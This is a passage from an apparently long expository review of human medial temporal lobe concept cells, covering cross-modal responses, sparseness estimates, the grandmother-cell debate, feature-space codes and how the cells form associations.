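A comparison with an earlier dataset from the same group limits what the result shows about identity. Some units in that dataset responded to pictures of two or more different people or things, usually related ones. Response strength differed significantly in only 14% of the pairs from different identities, no more than for two pictures of one person. So if a neuron fires to both Bill and Hillary Clinton, its spike count is unlikely to show which of them the patient is looking at, and the brain must get that information from other neurons. Latency was somewhat more informative. It differed in 19% of the pairs from different identities, about twice the share for pictures of one person.

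Rey and colleagues suggest that the sets of medial temporal neurons activated by two pictures of the same person overlap by about 80%, while those activated by a picture and the person's written name overlap by about 40%. This would let the brain register that the picture and the name refer to the same person while still distinguishing a face from a written word. These figures are rough estimates based on how often single units responded to both stimuli. Nobody has recorded a whole set of active neurons and counted the overlap.

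### Smells

A neuron that responds to both the written and spoken word "orange" might be tuned to the word rather than the fruit. If it also responds to the smell of an orange, that suggests it is tuned to the fruit, because the smell contains no word.

*Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* reports recordings from 2,416 neurons in 17 patients over 27 sessions. The patients smelled 15 odours and an odourless control, eight times each. In the first four rounds they said whether they liked each odour, and in the last four they picked its name from four options, getting 74% right.

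A neuron counted as odour-modulated if its firing varied significantly with the odour. About 40% of neurons met this criterion in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell, compared with about 20% in the amygdala, 14% in the entorhinal cortex and 12% in the hippocampus. The parahippocampal cortex had 5%, the share expected by chance. These figures are much higher than the share of neurons tuned to any one celebrity, but the criterion is looser, because a neuron can meet it by firing slightly more to half the odours than to the other half.

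The researchers also tested responses to pictures related to the odours. Surprisingly, neurons in the piriform cortex, a region usually associated with smell, distinguished between these pictures. Many neurons, especially there and in the amygdala, carried information about both odours and pictures. A neuron can do this without representing a concept, for example by responding to the smell of oranges and a photograph of garlic. But some neurons responded to an odour and a picture that matched in meaning. These neurons behave like concept cells and respond to smell, which the celebrity experiments did not test.

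The amygdala therefore looks more multimodal when tested with smells than with names, for which the hippocampus ranks higher. A plausible reason is that the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell, projects directly to the piriform cortex and the amygdala, while the hippocampus receives smell information later. A ranking of regions by cross-modal invariance depends on which modalities the experimenters chose.

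Firing in the piriform cortex mainly followed the odour's chemical identity, whereas firing in the hippocampus followed what the patient perceived. In sessions where hippocampal firing distinguished the odours better, patients also identified them better. This fits the multi-unit that fired to the Baha'i Temple in a patient who mistook the building for the Sydney Opera House.

### Pronouns and thoughts

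The name "Oprah Winfrey" always refers to the same woman, but who "he" refers to depends on the words before it. A neuron therefore cannot be tuned to Shrek, the cartoon ogre, by responding to the word "he" alone.

In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024) used this to test whether concept cells follow the meaning of a text. Twenty-two patients in the Netherlands and Britain took part (Dolan, 2024, *Concept cells and pronouns*). A screening session with pictures of celebrities, friends and relatives identified cells that responded to particular people. The patients then read pairs of short sentences containing those people's names and answered a question about who a pronoun in them referred to. Dijksterhuis's doctoral thesis, *Small neurons, big concepts*, gives the example "Shrek and Doris walked into a bar.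 He sat at the table."

The recordings came from 392 micro-wires in the hippocampus over 49 sessions, and the analysis included 307 units whose firing rose above baseline during the task. Each session used three names, two of one sex and one of the other, so the same pronoun could refer to the cell's preferred person or to someone else, or be ambiguous between two people of the same sex.

Cells that were selective for a name fired again when a later pronoun referred to that person. ScienceAlert's *Pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains study finds* describes one cell's responses to sentences about Shrek and the singer Courtney Love. The cell fired at the name "Shrek", its activity faded, and it fired again at "he" but not at "she". It did not respond to "he" if Shrek had not appeared in the first sentence, so a preference for the word "he" cannot explain the pattern. Neither can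 activity left over from reading the name, which should have been present at "she" as well.

The cells were more active at the pronoun on trials in which the patient later answered correctly. In ambiguous sentences about Shrek and Donald Trump, patients decided for themselves who had sat down. On trials in which they chose Shrek, a Shrek cell had responded more strongly to his name, before the pronoun appeared. That response may have influenced the choice, or the patient may have been paying more attention to Shrek, which would have both strengthened the response and made choosing him more likely.

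The task may also have encouraged the effect. The patients knew they would be asked about the pronoun, so they had a reason to think of the person as soon as they read it. People have less reason to do this in ordinary reading, where sex alone often doesn't show whom a pronoun refers to. It is not yet known whether concept cells respond as reliably to pronouns in a novel.

Some experiments use neither a name nor a pronoun. Roy describes one from 2010 in which patients saw two superimposed pictures, for example of Jennifer Aniston and the actor James Brolin, and tried to make one of them clearer by thinking about it. A computer adjusted the visibility of each picture every tenth of a second according to the firing of four neurons, each tuned to a different picture. Patients made the target fully visible in 596 of 864 trials, ended up with the wrong picture in 202, and ran out of time in 66.

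Roy takes this as evidence of multimodal invariance, because the same neuron responds to a sight and to a thought. The patients did have considerable control, but the thought was probably a visual image, as Roy acknowledges. The feedback also makes the score harder to interpret, because once a picture started to become clearer, it would have made its own neuron fire more, and a small initial advantage could grow into a complete success. The experiment is better evidence that a concept cell can respond without a matching change on the screen than that it responds to something nonvisual.

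### How many cells pass, and how soon they fire

Three studies give a figure for how many picture-selective responses extend to the written name, but they start from different groups.

| Study | Starting group | Share with a response to the written name |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 experiment | 132 units that responded to at least one picture | 6% |
| Rey and colleagues, 2020 | 47 pairings of a unit with an identity | 38% |
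| 2026 sleep study | 314 units that responded to exactly one picture | 27% |

The 6% includes units from sessions without written names and units from the parahippocampal and entorhinal cortex, where only one unit responded to a name. The 2020 study recorded only from the hippocampus and amygdala. The 38% has a different bias because once a unit had qualified for a person at a threshold of five standard deviations above baseline, Rey and colleagues accepted its other responses to that person at four, which raised the total from 134 to 159. The 27% from *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* lies between the two and comes from the largest sample.

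By any of these figures, most neurons that respond selectively to a picture of someone show no detectable response to that person's written name. Some may still respond to the name, but too weakly or variably to meet the criterion, so they aren't necessarily all visual neurons. Researchers also find the cells by showing photographs and only then test the names, so their counts miss any neuron that responds to a spoken name but to no photograph. A screening session with 100 spoken names would show how many such neurons there are.

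Responses to pictures typically begin after 200 to 600 milliseconds, according to the 2014 review by Rey and colleagues. In the 2020 study, responses to both written and spoken names began later than those to pictures, and responses to spoken names were late enough that the researchers moved some of their counting windows by an extra 100 milliseconds. Part of the delay for spoken names is unavoidable, because a listener has to hear enough of the name to recognise it, while a picture appears all at once.

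Smells take longer still. A decoder using 200 neurons from one region could identify the odour from the first 400 milliseconds of firing in the amygdala, but needed 850 milliseconds in the entorhinal cortex and 1,100 in the hippocampus. These figures measure how long a stretch of firing the decoder needed, not when individual neurons began to respond, so they do not translate directly into latencies. Breathing adds to the delay, since an odour has to reach the nose first.

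A written name, though, appears all at once, like a picture, and the neuron still responds to it later. The brain may need longer to recognize a person from a written name than from a face. The delay could also arise because the patient reads the name and pictures the face, and the neuron responds to the imagined face. Latency alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Recordings from someone who cannot form mental images would be a more direct test, but they would be possible only if such a patient needed the electrodes for medical reasons.

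## How many neurons represent one concept

Researchers can't directly count the neurons that respond to a concept such as Jennifer Aniston, because the two medial temporal lobes hold about a billion neurons and a recording session picks up only a few dozen units. But they can treat those units as a sample of the neurons, and the pictures shown as a sample of the things the patient knows. They can then use the share of tests that draw a response to estimate how many neurons respond to one concept and how many concepts one neuron responds to.

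### An estimate from first principles

Let *a*, the sparseness, be the fraction of all the things a person knows to which a neuron responds. Assume for now that *a* is the same for every neuron and that responses to different pictures are independent. The probability that a neuron does not respond to a given picture is 1 − a, and the probability that it responds to none of 100 pictures is (1 − a)¹⁰⁰. Therefore

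probability of at least one response = 1 − (1 − a)¹⁰⁰

This comes to 39% if *a* is 0.5% and over 99% if *a* is 5%. At 5%, almost every unit in a session should respond to something. In practice only a minority do, which suggests that *a* is below 1%.

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues applied this reasoning to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients, an enlarged version of the 2005 data. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, and 7.9 of the units (19%) responded to at least one picture. Setting 1 − (1 − *a*)⁸⁸ equal to 0.19 gives *a* ≈ 0.24%.

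The paper's own method also takes account of uncertainty. It starts from the assumption that every value of *a* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and then updates that assumption with the recordings. For one unit that responds to *k* of *S* pictures, the resulting probability density is

density(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)^(S − k)

where C(S, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures from *S*. A single unit doesn't narrow things down much. Even if it responds to none of 100 pictures, the mean of this distribution is still about 1%, largely because of the even-handed starting assumption. Forty unresponsive units are much stronger evidence for a low value, so the researchers derived one distribution from each whole session and averaged the 34 results.

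The average distribution peaks at 0.23% and has a mean of 0.54%. When the researchers lowered the response threshold from five standard deviations above baseline to three, the peak rose to 0.70% and the mean to 1.2%. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

The sparseness *a* is the fraction of all neuron-concept pairs in which the neuron responds to the concept. On average, then, each concept activates a fraction *a* of the neurons, and each neuron responds to a fraction *a* of the concepts a person knows. With a billion neurons, about 5 million respond to Aniston if *a* is 0.54%, and a little over 2 million if it is 0.23%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, as estimated in 1987, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them at a sparseness of 0.54%.

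Waydo and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits. The pictures showed things the patients knew well, which probably draw more responses than less familiar things. Electrodes also miss silent neurons. In the rat hippocampus, about 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode, but researchers usually identify only one to five units. However, the figures could be too low if some recorded neurons play no part in representing objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raises the mean estimate from 0.54% to 0.9%.

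### Most of the neurons are almost silent

The assumption that all neurons have the same sparseness is wrong, and the first sign of this is in the paper itself. Waydo and colleagues calculate that, at a sparseness of 0.54%, an average session should have 15.9 responsive units and 17.9 pictures that draw a response. The actual averages were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. They describe the agreement as very good, which is fair for the pictures, but the predicted number of units is about twice the actual number. Since roughly the expected number of responses came from half the expected number of units, some units must respond to more things than the average suggests, and many others to fewer.

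In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, Magyar and Collins (2014) tested this by fitting models with one and two populations of neurons to published counts of how many pictures each unit had responded to. Sessions averaged 97 pictures. The table gives the counts for 1,194 units in the hippocampus. The predictions come from the binomial formula and the fitted values.

| Pictures that drew a response | Recorded units | One population | Two populations |
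|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0 | 18 |

With one population, the best value of *a* is 0.26%, which predicts twice as many units with a single response as the recordings contain and almost none with four or more. Adding a group of silent units improves the fit but leaves too few units with exactly one response. A model with two active populations does fit the data, with 6% of the units responding to 2.6% of the pictures and the other 94% responding to 0.1%. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, an earlier paper co-written by Collins, had predicted the shape of this distribution from the summary figures published in 2005, so the second population is not just an extra parameter added to improve the fit.

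Many recorded units contain more than one neuron, which makes the neurons look more responsive than they are. Assuming that a third of the units are single neurons and the rest are pairs, Magyar and Collins estimate that 4% of hippocampal neurons respond to 2.4% of the pictures and the other 96% respond to 0.06%. This two-population model fits the entorhinal cortex about as well, the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex poorly. Even in the hippocampus, two populations may be a simplification, because a continuous spread of response rates within each population would produce almost the same counts.

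The correction changes the number of concepts per neuron much more than the number of neurons per concept. Averaged over both populations, about 0.15% of neurons respond to a given concept, or 1.5 million in a billion. If a person knows 10,000 to 30,000 concepts, a neuron in the responsive minority responds to 240 to 720 of them, and a neuron in the quiet majority responds to 6 to 18.

Which neurons are reported in the literature also matters, because researchers who select units with a single preferred picture are mostly studying a different population from those who select the most responsive units. In the model, about 99 of the 113 units that responded to exactly one picture belong to the larger population, which rarely responds, and most of the units that responded to several pictures belong to the smaller one.

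Whether a neuron counts as quiet depends on the stimuli used to test it, though. Magyar and Collins point out that if the stimuli were musical tunes instead of famous people, some of the quiet neurons might respond often and some of the responsive ones hardly at all.

They also doubt that 10,000 to 30,000 is the right number of concepts. Adults know tens of thousands of words and can remember thousands of pictures seen in one day, so if "concept" includes individual memories, the total could be a million. Seeing Aniston may also bring several related concepts to mind at once. They write the relation as

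sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per neuron) / total concepts

With a million concepts and a sparseness of 0.06%, the number of concepts each picture activates times the number each neuron helps represent is 600. If each picture activates 20 concepts, for example, each neuron helps represent 30. The recordings give only the product, not the two factors separately.

### What the grandmother cell dispute is about

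The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers revived the grandmother cell hypothesis in 2009. Its central claim, as Roy reports it, is that each neuron "codes for" a single familiar person or object and plays no direct part in representing any other. Bowers does not limit each concept to a single neuron, and most theories of this kind assume many redundant copies. The hypothesis therefore allows two million neurons for Aniston, but not if they also represent a hundred other things.

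Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, took the estimate of 50 to 150 objects per neuron as evidence against the grandmother-cell hypothesis. Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all show the same person. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, point out that the estimate is of distinct things, not pictures of them. If each neuron responded to only one thing, *a*, the fraction of known things that a neuron responds to, would equal one divided by the number of things the person knows. With *a* at 0.2% or more, that person could know at most 500 things.

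The argument is correct, but it depends on the average sparseness, which does not describe most neurons. At the 0.06% that Magyar and Collins found for the majority, the limit rises to about 1,700 things. They add that the wires may miss up to nine neurons in ten because those neurons are silent. If so, the figure for the majority falls to 0.006% and the limit rises to about 17,000, which is within the range Waydo and colleagues assumed for the objects an adult recognises. Magyar and Collins think a one-concept code is ruled out, but only because they believe people have at least hundreds of thousands of concepts. For the responsive minority, a one-concept code looks untenable on any of these numbers.

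Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a neuron "codes for", which Bowers distinguishes from what it responds to. A 1981 model of reading, with units for strokes, letters and whole words, illustrates the difference. The input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and partly activates the unit for "blue", yet each of these units stands for only one word. Bowers holds that a neuron can likewise code for one thing while responding weakly to similar things, and that the brain identifies that one thing only when the neuron's firing passes a threshold.

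Plaut and McClelland (McClelland helped build that model) reply that this changes what the hypothesis is about. Deleting the unit for "time" stops the model from treating "time" as a word, because the model stored that knowledge only in the connections to that unit, even though other words also activate it. The hypothesis is then about where knowledge is stored, but nearly all the evidence offered for it concerns activity, so recordings alone can't show whether it is true.

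Removing neurons could, at least in principle, show how many of them represent one concept. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2023) describes a test in a Kohonen network, a grid of artificial units that organises itself so that neighbouring units respond to similar inputs. The network had learned to tell trees from other things, and removing units specific to one category did not affect its performance. The article adds that there seem to be no patients who have lost the ability to recognise just one face or object.

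The network result shows that a unit can be selective without being necessary for the task. The absence of such patients is weaker evidence. If a million Aniston neurons are scattered among a billion others in the medial temporal lobe, no stroke or operation would destroy only those neurons. Damage to this region also impairs memory much more than recognition, as H.M.'s case showed.

#### What counts as one thing

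Plaut and McClelland think the deepest problem with giving each thing its own neuron is defining what counts as a thing. They doubt that Bowers has a neuron for a particular piece of toast he ate one morning. He had never seen that piece before, so he must have recognised it from experience with other toast. The theory could instead assign neurons to kinds of toast, but toast varies in bread, browning and spread, and however finely the theory divides the kinds, it will leave out distinctions that matter to someone.

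In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers answers that the theory covers only familiar categories. McClelland needs a neuron for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip neuron is enough, and the other active neurons along the visual pathway account for how this tulip looks. This removes the objection that there aren't enough neurons for every possible sight, but it makes the theory harder to test, because "category" now covers both tulips in general and one's own grandmother. A reader objected in a comment on the post that a grandmother is not a category.

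Roy widens the term further by counting neurons that respond to animals, houses or threatening monkey faces as grandmother cells, because he considers a category a complex concept. Similarly, a neuron that responds to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda could be called a grandmother cell for "Jedi". If researchers can choose concepts this freely, no pair of related responses could count against the hypothesis. Only responses to things that the patient does not connect in any way could do so, and a researcher would have to establish that lack of connection without relying on the neuron's responses.

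The Aniston neuron might instead represent something she brings to mind. Magyar and Collins suggest it might be the memory of an episode of her show. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* argues that concept neurons carry factual knowledge instead, because any stimulus that evokes the concept makes them fire. In its recordings, other hippocampal neurons fired differently when a particular word was repeated a few minutes later, whereas a neuron for the word's meaning should have responded both times.

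The word "distributed" is just as ambiguous. Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, calls a code localist if the activity of a single unit has "meaning and interpretation" on its own, even when many units share the meaning. He reserves "distributed" for dense codes and concludes that the brain has none. Plaut and McClelland call a code distributed if each thing activates many units and each unit helps represent many things, however small the fraction of active units. The explicit code described in 2005 is localist by Roy's definition but distributed by theirs, and no recording could show that either definition is wrong.

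For this reason Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, propose replacing the labels, which they regard as points on one continuum, with a measure of sparseness. That would help, but there is more than one measure. A common alternative to the fraction *a*, which Magyar and Collins criticise, is the square of a neuron's mean firing rate divided by the mean of its squared rates. For example, a neuron might fire 20 spikes a second to one picture, 2 a second to each of fifty others and none to another fifty. It would respond strongly to one picture in 101, or about 1%, but the alternative measure would give 0.24, mostly because of the weak firing to the other pictures. By this measure, certain hippocampal neurons in monkeys average about 0.34. This seems to contradict the human recordings, but the difference may be largely due to the choice of formula.

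### Neurons tuned to a region of face space

Everyone in that dispute describes neurons by the things they represent. A newer challenge is that the neurons might represent features instead, in which case a neuron would respond to Aniston because she is one of many things that happen to have the right combination of features.

Bowers describes a 2017 study of the monkey visual cortex by Chang and Tsao, in which each face was a point in a 50-dimensional space. Each neuron's firing rate followed the face's position along one axis. The rate was roughly w · x + b, where x lists the face's features and w is the neuron's preferred direction. About 200 neurons together were enough to specify a face, which Chang and Tsao took as evidence against neurons for individual faces. Bowers objects that the monkeys had never seen the people whose faces were used, and *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother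 cells* raises the same objection to the evidence against such neurons in general. The objection is fair because the human experiments deliberately used people the patients knew.

An axis code does not seem to extend to the human medial temporal lobe. *Task Modulation of Single-Neuron Activity in the Human Amygdala and Hippocampus* tested whether firing followed a linear combination of physical features such as face shape and skin tone. In the simplest of three models, 6.2% of neurons passed this test while people judged how trustworthy a face looked and 5.6% while they judged dominance, compared with 5% expected by chance.

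Cao, Wang and colleagues proposed a region code in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*. In their account, the early layers of a face-recognition network encode the axes of a face space, and later layers encode regions of that space. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex would correspond to the early layers, and medial temporal neurons to the later ones.

Suppose faces vary along two features, and the photographs of Aniston lie near the point (3, 1). An axis neuron that follows the first feature fires twice as strongly to a face at (6, 1) as to hers. A region neuron that fires to anything within a distance of 1 from (3, 1) fires to Aniston and to anyone who resembles her closely enough, but not to the face at (6, 1). A linear model would not detect such a region neuron, so the negative results above are not evidence against one.

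This account explains why a neuron responds to many photographs of one person, and why it sometimes responds to two people. These explanations give it only limited support, because it relies on two late layers of the network in which faces of the same person already cluster together. A neuron that responds to a region around one such cluster detects that person's face, so testing more photographs of Aniston can't distinguish a region neuron from a concept cell. The two accounts make different predictions about strangers whose faces fall inside the region and about stimuli that aren't faces.

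*A neuronal code for object representation and memory* applies the method to objects. Fifteen patients viewed 500 photographs, ten from each of 50 categories, and reported when a picture repeated. The researchers recorded 1,204 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus and used a late layer of a deep network to place the pictures in a feature space. They analysed only the 874 neurons that fired more than 0.15 times a second on average.

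That filter could exclude concept cells, which are among the least active neurons. The 2005 Aniston unit had a baseline rate of about 0.03 spikes a second. A similar unit would stay in the analysis only if its responses raised its average fivefold, which is difficult when its preferred category makes up 2% of the pictures. Also, the photographs showed generic objects rather than particular people and places that mattered to the patients. A study like this can reveal whether region neurons exist, but it is poorly suited to determining whether the Aniston neuron is one of them.

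Arruda and Quian Quiroga, who defend concept cells, have made related objections to the face work's single presentations and low threshold. Their objections are reasonable, because a threshold of two standard deviations lets through many chance responses. If those responses are to similar faces, the neuron can seem to respond to a region of face space. But requiring strong, repeatable responses can also mislead. A researcher who counts only the strongest responses will find neurons that seem to respond to isolated stimuli, even if their firing declines gradually as stimuli become less similar.

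### Predicting firing from word embeddings

Feature spaces can represent words as well as images. In a language model, words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. A contextual embedding also depends on the surrounding text, so "bank" has different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan."

*Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* compares a language model's word embeddings with recordings from the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area in the frontal lobe. The researchers treated the pattern of neural responses to each word as a "brain embedding" and found that these patterns related to one another much as the model's embeddings did. They present this as support for the view that the brain encodes language as vectors instead of symbols and rules. Concept cells are not found in the inferior frontal gyrus, but Franch, Hayden,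 Sheth and colleagues have made a similar argument for the hippocampus, where they predict neurons' firing from word embeddings.

The simplest version models a neuron's firing as b + w · e, where e is the word's embedding. The experimenter fits w and b to part of the recording and tests them on the rest. If the prediction beats chance, the neuron carries some of the information in the embedding, but it may not have a graded code. A neuron might fire ten spikes to "Shrek" and none to any other word. The fitted weights will then point roughly towards the embedding of "Shrek", and the model will predict strong firing to "Shrek", moderate firing to "ogre" and little to "carburettor". That prediction correlates with the real firing, although the neuron is silent for "ogre". The model's error on words with similar embeddings, such as "ogre", distinguishes this neuron from one with a graded code.

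Population recordings have the same ambiguity. For *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), Reber, Bausch and colleagues recorded 4,917 medial temporal units in 25 patients, who viewed 100 images from ten categories. A program trained to recognise a category from the firing patterns also recognised it from the patterns evoked by images not used in training. This shows that related things evoke similar patterns. Either a graded code for meaning or very selective neurons that each respond to a few related concepts would produce this result. If one neuron responds to lions and tigers and another to tigers and bears, the patterns for the three animals overlap, even though neither neuron responds to animals in general.

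A concept-cell account predicts that a neuron should fire at nearly full strength to some concepts and stay near baseline for others that are almost as close in meaning. The nearly binary responses reported by Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) fit this prediction, but they compared stimuli representing only a few people at a time, too few to trace how firing changes with distance in meaning.

The pronoun experiment does not help to decide between the accounts, because both can explain why a Shrek neuron fires at "he" after a sentence about Shrek. The neuron may represent the concept of Shrek, or it may respond to a contextual embedding of "he", which can also carry information about Shrek.

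### Recordings that would separate the accounts

The three accounts make different predictions for a neuron that responds to photographs of Aniston.

| Test | Region of a visual space | Graded code for meaning | Concept cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who looks like her | Fires | Little or no response | Little or no response |
| Her written or spoken name | No response | Fires | Fires, in the stricter use of the term |
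| Other people, ordered by how close they are to her in meaning | Follows appearance only | Falls off gradually | Fires to a few, stays near baseline for the rest |
| One ambiguous face, recognised as her on some trials | Same firing each time | Follows recognition | Follows recognition |

Unfamiliar faces provide the most direct test of the visual account, and networks make this test easy to set up. Experimenters can search a large collection for strangers' faces that the network places closer to the centre of a neuron's region than some photographs of Jennifer Aniston. If the neuron fires to those photographs of Aniston but not to the strangers' faces, a simple region in the network's space can't explain its response.

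*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) describes a study by Quian Quiroga and colleagues in which patients saw blends of two familiar faces, such as Whoopi Goldberg and Bob Marley. A neuron that responded more to Goldberg fired strongly when the patient recognised the blend as her, but not when the patient recognised it as Marley. A simple classifier could predict the patient's decision from the firing.

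The result is hard to explain if the neuron responds to a region defined by the picture alone. A region in the brain's own face space explains it better, because noise there could push the same blend towards Goldberg on one trial and towards Marley on the next. The neuron and the patient's answer would then agree because both depend on the same noisy visual signal. Testing with names avoids this problem, but most picture-selective neurons show no detectable response to names, so those neurons may still be responding to a visual region.

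Testing whether a neuron encodes a single concept or responds in a graded way to related meanings takes far more stimuli than a standard session provides. A neuron with a sparseness of 0.06% responds on average to about one thing in 1,700. Showing that many pictures six times each, for one second each time, would take nearly three hours without breaks. Speech can present concepts faster. An hour of a spoken story contains thousands of words, many with closely related meanings, so researchers could record from patients listening to stories and trace how a neuron's firing changes across words related to its preferred concept. To be convincing, such a study would have to keep neurons that hardly ever fire in the analysis.

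## How concept cells acquire their tuning and take part in memory

Concept cells must acquire their tuning to people such as Oprah Winfrey through experience, and some do so quickly. In the 2009 study that added spoken names, some cells responded to photographs of the researchers, whom the patient had met only a day or two before. But these recordings don't show how the cells responded before the patient met the researchers. To observe a change in tuning, an experimenter has to find out what a cell responds to, teach the patient something new and then test the cell again.

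### Learning that a relative was at the Eiffel Tower

*Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* describes an experiment with 14 patients. After a screening session, the researchers chose three to eight pairs of pictures, each with a person or animal and a landmark. For each pair, they had found a neuron that fired in response to one picture but not the other. They then pasted a cutout of the person or animal in front of the landmark to make a composite that looked like a holiday photograph.

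The patient first saw each single picture six times, so that the team could measure how the cells fired before learning. About 15 rounds followed, in which the patient saw the composites, then the single pictures again, and then picked the landmark that went with each face. Next, the patient saw each landmark and named the person who had been there. Finally, the team repeated the first part. The whole session took less than half an hour.

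One hippocampal neuron fired at 13.1 spikes a second when the patient saw a picture of a family member and at 3.6, about its baseline rate, when the patient saw the Eiffel Tower. The patient learned to pair the two after seeing a composite image of them once, and from then on the neuron fired at 7.6 spikes a second to the tower alone. Its firing to the other landmarks fell from 5.3 to 3.8 spikes a second, so the neuron had not simply become more excitable.

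Of the 613 recorded units, 51 responded to a picture before learning. Twenty-one of these (41%) came to respond to the paired picture as well, compared with two or three expected by chance. Fourteen responded first to the person and later also to the landmark, and seven did the reverse. Across the 21 units, the response to the paired picture rose on average to 2.8 times its earlier level.

Patients needed a median of two rounds to learn a pair, and the neurons' firing seems to have changed just as abruptly. Firing rises gradually when averaged by round, but sudden changes would also produce a gradual average if they happened in different rounds for different pairs. When the researchers aligned the recordings to the round in which the patient learned each pair, the slope of the firing curve roughly doubled, from 1.6 to 3.1.

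A cell that starts firing to the Eiffel Tower may have become tuned to it, or the tower may remind the patient of the relative and the cell may respond to that thought. If the cell is responding to a reminder, its response should come later. In 8 of the 21 units, the response to the new picture came later than the response to the old one, and in the other 13 the researchers found no significant delay. Those 13 are the better evidence for a change in tuning, although a short delay could have gone unnoticed.

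Of the 562 units that had responded to nothing before learning, only 12 responded to any picture afterwards, fewer than the 28 expected by chance. New associations therefore seem to use cells that already respond to one of the two things being associated. The experiment shows how a cell that responds to a relative comes to respond to the Eiffel Tower as well, but not how it first came to respond to the relative. Even the cells that fired to the researchers may have started out responding to a related concept, such as doctors or the hospital.

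### Related concepts share some of their cells

If links like these last, a cell that responds to several things should respond to things that the patient connects. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a suggestive example, a hippocampal neuron that responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*

*Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) tested whether such cases are typical. Twelve patients rated how strongly they related 10 to 15 of the pictures to one another. In one patient, a unit responded to pictures of three relatives and two celebrities. The patient's average association score was 0.89 for pairs in which both pictures made the unit fire, and 0.12 for pairs in which only one did. The difference was significant across the 19 single units that responded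 to more than one picture.

A full session of 100 pictures makes 4,950 pairs, too many for a patient to rate, so for a larger test the researchers used web searches, counting how often two names appeared together relative to how often each appeared on its own. The result held for 261 units in 49 patients. Visual similarity, familiarity and broad categories did not explain it. For example, two actors who activated the same cell tended to be more closely associated than other pairs of actors. The responses began after 253 milliseconds on average, compared with 409 milliseconds in an earlier study in which patients recalled a picture from a cue, so most were probably not caused by one picture reminding the patient of another.

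The effect is reliable but small. A neuron that responds to one picture has about a 4% chance of responding to a second if the two are strongly associated, and about a 1% chance if they are weakly associated. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, 41% of the responsive cells began responding to the new picture within minutes. The two studies used different criteria, but the gap between 4% and 41% is so wide that most new links probably fade. If most of them lasted, these cells would respond to almost everything after a few years of ordinary life.

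#### How much overlap links two concepts

The neurons that respond to a concept are called its assembly. If the assemblies for two people share neurons, thinking of one person can partly activate the other's assembly. But if they shared too many neurons, the brain could no longer represent one person without the other.

In *When shared concept cells support associations*, Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off in a simulated attractor network. The neurons of an assembly in such a network excite one another, so activating some tends to activate the rest. They found that two assemblies must share a minimum fraction of their neurons for the network to link the two concepts reliably, but that above a maximum fraction the network can no longer retrieve one concept without the other.

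A much simpler example with invented numbers shows why both limits exist. Suppose the assemblies for Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow have 1,000 neurons each, and every active neuron sends one unit of input to each other member of any assembly it belongs to. A neuron fires when it receives 100 units, and random background activity supplies 0 to 70. While Aniston's assembly is active, each neuron that belongs only to Kudrow's assembly receives one unit from every neuron the two assemblies share.

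| Shared neurons | Input to Kudrow's remaining neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 72 | Aniston never brings Kudrow to mind |
| 40 | 40 to 110 | Aniston sometimes brings Kudrow to mind |
| 150 | 150 to 220 | Neither woman can come to mind alone |

In this example, the limits are 30 and 100 shared neurons, or 3% and 10% of an assembly. Two unrelated assemblies would fall far below both limits, sharing only one or two neurons if each concept activates 0.15% of neurons at random.

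The limits in a realistic network depend on its details. *Formation and retrieval of cell assemblies*, which models part of the mouse hippocampus, follows Gastaldi and colleagues in treating an overlap of 4–5% as suitable for recalling concepts both separately and together. That is close to the 4% measured in patients, but De Falco and Quian Quiroga worked on both the recordings and the theory, so the match does not confirm an independent prediction.

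Sharing also makes individual neurons less informative. Before learning, a decoder could tell a picture of a person from a picture of a landmark 72% of the time, using the firing of cells that later linked the two. After learning, its accuracy fell to 56%. This is consistent with *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* (Rey, De Falco and colleagues, 2018), which found that most neurons with several preferred pictures responded similarly to each of them.

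### Firing for a concept that is only in mind

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* that a cell can also fire while a picture is shown without being tuned to that picture. They used a comparison task in which each trial began with a question such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?". The patient then saw two pictures, one after the other, and chose the one that answered the question.

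The researchers recorded 2,512 units in 12 patients, using four pictures per session. Of these, 128 responded to exactly one of the four pictures. The researchers counted 61 of these 128 as concept neurons because they also fired more to questions that named the preferred item.

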